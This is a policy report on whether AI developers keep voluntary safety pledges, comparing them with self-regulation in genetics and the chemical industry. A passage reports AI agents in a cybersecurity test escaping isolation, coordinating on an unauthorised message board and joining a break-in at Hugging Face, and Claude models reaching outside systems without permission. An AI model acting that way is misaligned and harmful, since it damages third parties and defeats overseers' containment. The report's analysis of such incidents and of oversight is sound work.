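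Every company had described its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had clear arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study's summary gives an average of 17 per cent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, so the average can't be above 21 per cent.

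A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them. Publishing details of security can help thieves, and the companies had promised to publish reports on their models but no other evidence. Some companies that scored zero barely develop models at all. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can also earn a point by publishing a policy, whether or not its employees follow it.

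The vague wording of the commitments made scoring harder. Two scorers working separately agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had an average score of 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent, but the documents can't show whether the members were more careful or just published more. They also can't show what the promises achieved, since a company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

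The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got better than a D in the weakest area, "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Companies can use the questionnaire to disclose practices they haven't published, but the panel has to take most answers on trust.

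OpenAI could score 83 per cent in one exercise and a C+ in the other because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises, while the Institute's experts judged whether the companies' practices were good enough.

### Promises that companies changed or broke

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. The White House commitments included publishing reports on significant new models. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing a report on it. Google called the early version experimental. The breach was small, and Google corrected it once people noticed.

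A more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most powerful models. It also said that a single company would struggle to put in place some of the safeguards future models would need.

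Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that people had relied on the promise is fair. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so its main argument against pausing alone was available when it made the promise and gained trust from it. A promise to stop also matters most when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached. The company changed its policy openly and through its own procedure, so it didn't break its rules, but that offers only a little reassurance to anyone deciding how much to rely on the next version.

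Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to depart from its commitments if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully rise, but it makes both judgements itself.

A company can also fail to control its models without breaking a commitment. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI may still have fully complied with its framework, which required safeguards during development only for models at the highest threshold.

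A more damaging report, in the *New York Times*, was that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before the break-in (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Executives had reportedly asked for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Anthropic has disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into outside systems without permission, and Meta has also reported an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

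In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job.

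Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. A company has good reason to protect secrets, and an employee can misuse a legitimate contact. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

### Evidence of restraint

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to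 projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The press reports agree with his essay but also depend on it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the original schedule or shown that the extra weeks made the model safer.

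The delay probably puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working for six weeks increases that length by about 27 per cent. But the delay doesn't affect any product that Anthropic now sells, and the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing 11 days earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls the company's measures "first steps" that it hopes to formalise. Anthropic delayed the model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, which shows that a company can be cautious without a commitment. However, nobody could have counted on this delay, and Anthropic hasn't promised another.

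Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators permanent access to the company, and Amodei says they have started work. This access may be more useful than the delay, because evaluators who work alongside employees could check claims about schedules and safeguards that the public has to take on trust.

### Why each developer has reason to move first

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a powerful new model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or release the model now. The invented figures below are their profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting each company's expected accident costs.

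| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| A releases now | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Both companies would rather wait together and earn $6 billion each than release together and earn $3 billion each. But if B waits, A can earn $8 billion instead of $6 billion by releasing now. If B releases now, A earns $3 billion by also releasing and only $1 billion by waiting. Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing. The same is true for B, so both release, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It also explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise to pause alone, since a company that keeps such a promise may earn only the $1 billion.

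Caution is easier because the same companies will race again over the next model. If B releases early this time, it gains $2 billion, but it may lose $3 billion in every later round because A will no longer trust it enough to wait. This threat works only if B cares about later rounds, and a company that thinks the next model will put it permanently ahead has little reason to.

If Amodei is right about a "race to the top", the figures in the table are wrong. He says that safety practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that competitors copy a practice once they start losing candidates over it. If a company that released early lost enough staff and business to reduce its $8 billion to $5 billion, it would do better to wait, as long as its rival waited too. The evidence for this is mainly his own account of recruiting at Anthropic. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom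 is "very real", and in September he called on developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026).

The table also leaves out harm to anyone other than the developers. If accidents mainly hurt people who can't make the companies pay, even two developers that trusted each other completely might agree to release their systems too soon.

### Conditional pledges, verification and antitrust

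A conditional pledge is a promise to wait as long as one's rivals do. It removes the danger of being the only one to wait, provided each company can find out what the others are doing. Suppose A has promised to wait but can release its own model at once if it discovers that B is about to break the agreement. If A finds out in time, both release and B earns $3 billion. If A doesn't, B earns $8 billion. With a 40 per cent chance of discovery, cheating earns B an average of

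0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6,

the same $6 billion as waiting. If the chance is any higher, B does better by keeping its promise. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but the larger the prize for coming first, the better it has to be. Outsiders may be able to notice a very large training run from its use of computing power. To learn what safety work a company has skipped, they would probably need evaluators inside it.

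A pledge that binds each company only if its rivals comply becomes harder to sustain as more companies join, because one careless developer is enough to release the others. If each of four rivals has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is 66 per cent. Anthropic's current policy has this weakness, because one of its two provisions for delay depends on strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. OpenAI's clause sets out when the company may relax its safeguards, but doesn't commit it to stronger ones if rivals agree to match them.

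American antitrust law may forbid competing developers from agreeing to wait, because the agreement would keep products off the market. A company can announce its own policy with little legal risk, but the risk grows when rivals settle the terms together. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could create an exemption. Clearance would let them agree on which tests a model must pass and how long they will wait. It wouldn't change the figures in the table, so they would still need a way to catch cheats.

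Clearance would need limits too, because large companies could use safety rules to shut out small ones. In August 2026 leading developers and the US government agreed on another voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that its rules were secret. Outsiders also can't check whether companies follow the rules without seeing them.

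### The pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles had held in Scotland.

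| | White House commitments, 2023 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 signatories by July 2024 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | No signatories, though people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others took part |
| Content | Eight commitments on testing, security and public reporting | Four layers of controls and audits | Ten principles on human accountability, caution at the frontier, the environment, work and fairness |
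| Who checks | Nobody | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | Nobody |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The first layer of the Joint Commitment consists of controls on what models can do and how they behave, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems. The second is a team inside the company that checks the controls and makes sure any faults get fixed. The third requires the company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The fourth is an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

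This is an improvement on 2023, because outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee. They will have more trouble finding out what the auditor discovered, since the reports go to the directors. The four layers also set no level of danger at which a company must stop. The earlier *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was stricter on this point, because companies pledged to keep risks below thresholds they had defined in advance.

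Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, fit each company's business and allow the public to verify them. The Joint Commitment is fairly precise about who should do the checking but much less precise about what counts as passing. It also makes the same demands of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as of companies that mainly train models. Several important developers are missing from it, including Microsoft and all the Chinese ones.

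The pressure behind the agreement is also weak. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Duball reports that the president still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) also describes it as a positive step that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks. The table of payoffs supports his view, because an audit that carries no penalty leaves the reward for moving first almost unchanged.

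The Dumfries House Principles are even less demanding. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). Without signatures, there is hardly a commitment for a company to break, though critics may still use the principles to embarrass a company that helped to write them.

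### How California's SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they are complying. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

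If a developer's framework says that outside testers will attack every new model before release, and the developer skips the tests to meet a deadline, California's attorney general can now take it to court under SB 53. Before the law took effect in 2026, the developer risked bad publicity. But if the framework says that outsiders will test a model "where appropriate", skipping the tests is probably legal. The developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking SB 53, as long as it explained why.

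In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules has an advantage when their meaning is disputed, although a court might be less willing than a journalist to accept its reading.

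The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, and in the invented race above, releasing early was worth an extra $2 billion. Other lawsuits may matter more. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating California's law on computer access, and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape blame by saying its agents acted on their own. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A published framework could help in such cases by showing the court what the company thought it should do.

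SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't expressly cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so it may not help an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they know most about their models. The law also requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies power to check it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California needs better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's contributors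 now works for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. So far the public has learned about the main incidents of 2026 from companies, journalists and METR. The office's first yearly summary is due from January 2027. It will combine the reports and leave out names, so it may show how often incidents happen but not which companies broke their commitments.

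## Self-imposed safety rules in genetics and the chemical industry

Scientists and companies in other fields wrote safety rules for their own dangerous work before AI laboratories did. Molecular biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, chemical manufacturers adopted common codes after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, and companies that make DNA to order agreed in 2009 to screen their customers. The biologists kept their promise best, but they had unusual help because the agency that funded much of their research soon began enforcing the rules.

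### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to work with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

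In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the resulting pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. However, nobody inspected the laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light.

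The pause was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew each other. Many of the American laboratories depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so they had reason to stay on good terms with it. The scientists also gave up very little, since they had to avoid only two kinds of experiment and the conference that would reconsider the pause was only seven months away.

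Commercial pressure was also weak, though not absent. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The technique's inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. In 1976, after the pause had ended, Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA.

Fear of outside rules also encouraged researchers to restrain themselves. *Trust in Science*, an article about a proposed ban on editing human embryos, quotes Berg as later explaining that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Some AI companies have adopted voluntary rules for the same reason.

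### Asilomar and the power of the grant

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed that research on recombinant DNA should resume under strict rules.

The scientists proposed matching the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using weak bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory if they got past the filters. The scientists also wanted to defer a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

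The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some of the riskier work, it required bacteria so weak that no more than about one in 100 million would survive in a natural environment. Research institutions had to set up biosafety committees to review experiments. The guidelines were not a statute, but an institution that ignored them could lose its NIH funding, so its managers had a reason to monitor their scientists.

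Some researchers broke these rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The case suggests that competition can quickly weaken scientists' compliance with rules they had willingly accepted. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the approval he needed. He lost research grants as a result, which shows that the funder was prepared to enforce its rules by withdrawing money.

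The NIH could not enforce its guidelines on private companies that took no federal money, but some local governments did. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there rather than hindering it. This is plausible, since a company can invest in a laboratory more safely when it knows what the city will allow.

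The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents. Nobody can tell how many accidents the precautions prevented, because the danger may have been small from the start, so the episode is weak evidence that the rules saved lives. It is good evidence, though, that scientists will follow rules they helped to write.

### What the scientists left out

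According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, attendance at Asilomar was by invitation only, and most of those invited were experts in the research they were judging. They focused on accidents and set aside what people might do with the technique on purpose.

The most serious omission at Asilomar was biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* connects this with the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had campaigned against such weapons. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, which a laboratory safety code could not prevent.

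The ethics of altering human beings also received little attention. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the subject dominated debate in the early 1970s and then gave way to arguments about safety and regulation. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists had earlier called for public discussion of the moral and political questions.

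The organisers could reasonably answer that 150 people could not have settled the future of human genetics in four days. The narrow agenda made agreement possible, but it also meant that the scientists decided which risks to consider, much as an AI developer does when it chooses the dangers its safety framework will cover.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a given genetic sequence, instead of extracting every gene they need from a living organism. The risk is that somebody might order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA, which embarrassed the industry and led to calls for regulation.

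The companies then had to agree on how carefully to check orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how an association founded by five German firms drafted a code that required a human expert to examine suspicious sequences. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, which didn't belong to the association, proposed automatically checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences that they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

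Supporters of the cheaper method withdrew it within months, after critics objected that it was weaker than what many firms already did. In November 2009 the same two manufacturers joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol included expert review. The trade publication GEN reported that these five companies made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. Because so few companies controlled the market, each could be fairly sure that its main competitors would bear the same cost.

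ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding announcement, lists five duties for members: screen the sequence, screen the customer, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with regulations. If an order matches a regulated pathogen, an expert decides whether to accept it, investigate the customer further or reject it.

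Before joining the consortium, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody has to test it again. The consortium had 23 members at the time.

### The sellers who don't screen

IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* estimates that the consortium covers roughly 80 per cent of the industry. A car safety rule with that coverage would prevent many deaths, but a criminal who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless seller. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

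Screening also puts a careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose a company sells a gene for $100 and would make a profit of $10 without screening. If screening costs an average of $4 an order, mostly for experts' time, a rival that skips it can charge $4 less and make the same profit. If better machines reduce the price to $40 and the profit to $4, screening uses up the whole profit. Epstein and colleagues report that DNA has become much cheaper to make but experts' time has not, so screening has risen as a share of costs. Screening gives a company some protection from lawsuits and scandal, but the company pays the experts every week and may never face a scandal.

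Published tests of compliance have found gaps. In one, most of the suppliers tested, including some consortium members, provided DNA that critics thought they should have withheld. The consortium called the test misleading and said its members had screened correctly. A later test exposed weaknesses in several screening programs, and the patched software then caught all but 3 per cent of the dangerous sequences. Both results support regular testing by outsiders, which the consortium's rules don't require.

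In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is harder than covering 80 per cent of the market, because a tiny seller counts as much as a large one. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily find out which suppliers are lax.

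### From guidance to conditions on funding

The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute had suggested a stronger measure, restricting which suppliers federally funded researchers could buy from. These researchers bought so much of the DNA that the government could influence suppliers this way. The White House adopted the idea in a 2024 framework for research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which missed its August deadline by 15 months.

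The new US policy on DNA screening finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening software and test suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

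This is the same pressure the NIH used in 1976, and it has the same gap. Laboratories that take no federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and a supplier that serves only those laboratories has little reason to start screening. Future administrations can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's role in it depends on funding.

British guidance, issued in October 2024, is weaker. It asks suppliers to check sequences and verify every customer, but Mehta and Hopkins point out that it is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. The European Union is considering a law that would make screening compulsory, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Foreign suppliers may adopt American rules anyway, because American buyers make an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases.

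Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the entire US market. They have a commercial motive, since a law would make their cheaper rivals pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could also entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Free screening software reduces this problem, though a small company would still need someone qualified to investigate the results.

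### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes emerge in industries that citizens and governments regard as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

The Canadian chemical industry developed a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the American trade association adopted it a few years later. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States and Britain, companies had to take part to belong to the national association.

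The American association let members assess their own progress and, unlike the nuclear industry, had no visiting inspectors. It could expel a company that neglected the codes, but was reluctant to throughout the 1990s.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that shared reputation may be too weak a motive for safety because the whole industry shares the cost of one company's failure. Suppose an accident would cost 100 chemical companies a total of $1 billion in lost business, shared equally. One company has a 5 per cent risk of causing such an accident and could halve it for $20 million. The precaution would save the industry $25 million on average, but the company's share of that saving would be only $250,000. It will probably skip the precaution unless somebody makes it pay more for an accident.

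### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members had become cleaner, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Because a large plant emits more than a small one, they compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then measured how quickly plants improved by this standard.

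Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. But emissions were falling across the industry, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore show that its emissions were falling and misleadingly credit the programme.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the study can't prove that joining made them worse. Members may have had more to gain from a good reputation because they were already under suspicion. In a 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes, Lenox and Nash found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies, while a forestry programme that did expel members attracted cleaner ones.

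Later research on the programme found mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied American plants from 1988 to 2001 and published two papers in 2013. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that it reduced accidents by about 69 per cent. The programme may have worked best where it showed companies how to do something they already wanted to do, such as preventing explosions, which destroy their own equipment and may kill their workers. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours instead.

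### Outside certification

By 2002 the association had responded to the criticism by adding compulsory security rules with outside verification, and it was replacing the programme's old codes with a single management system. It then required members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems. Basta, writing for the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, accepts that the programme may have begun as an attempt to prevent regulation, but considers its move to compulsory auditing remarkable.

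King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise, and he cites a federal report that credits them. This is evidence that the rules improved, but it is harder to establish that the air became cleaner. All the emissions and accident figures above come from before certification, so they can't show whether it helped. The auditors check a management system, and the similar environmental standard ISO 14001 has a mixed record. Members also pay their own auditors, as polluting plants did under the old system in Gujarat.

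Over the same period, the public lost one of its ways to question the industry. The association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a critic of the programme. He concluded that self-regulation could achieve some of what government regulation does, but not enough. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had similarly found that Responsible Care in Australia suffered from collective action problems and could not be relied on alone.

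### How AI laboratories compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Gene synthesis | Responsible Care | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly everyone in a small field | Most of the market, but not all sellers | Compulsory for members of the trade association | Most leading American developers, under different pledges |
| Monitoring | Local biosafety committees from 1976 | A test on joining; NIST checks of certified suppliers under the 2026 policy | Self-assessment, later outside auditors | Mostly internal, with some outside evaluators |
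| Penalties | Loss of research grants | Loss of customers with federal funding, once the policy takes effect | Expulsion, rarely if ever used in the 1990s | None under the pledges; fines in California for breaking a published framework |
| Outside backing | The NIH, then some cities | Federal research funders | Public pressure and environmental law | A few state laws and the EU's AI Act |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which also require stricter precautions for more dangerous work. The comparison is weaker on oversight, because an AI laboratory's own leaders decide whether its model is safe enough. In biology, a committee at the researcher's institution reviews the experiment, and a funder can punish the institution.

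There are also few frontier developers, just as there were few biologists involved in 1974 and few main DNA suppliers in 2009. That makes it easier to agree on a rule and notice who has broken it. But the biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, when hardly anyone was selling the results. An AI developer that pauses risks losing sales and its lead to rivals, so the race to copy the insulin gene is a closer parallel than the original pause.

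According to King, successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have impartial outsiders check compliance, and provide a forum for changing the rules. AI developers have such a forum in the Frontier Model Forum, and are beginning to admit outside evaluators. The pressure on them is less dependable, because their 2026 White House pledge carries no penalty and federal legislation looks unlikely.

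AI developers have no equivalent of the NIH, which can make safety rules a condition of funding. Their money comes from investors and customers, who mostly want better models sooner. The new DNA policy, which restricts what publicly funded researchers may buy, suggests one way to create similar pressure. A government could refuse to buy AI, or to let its grant-holders buy it, from developers that fail an outside audit. This would influence a developer only if the developer stood to lose more in sales to the government and its grant-holders than it would gain by releasing early.
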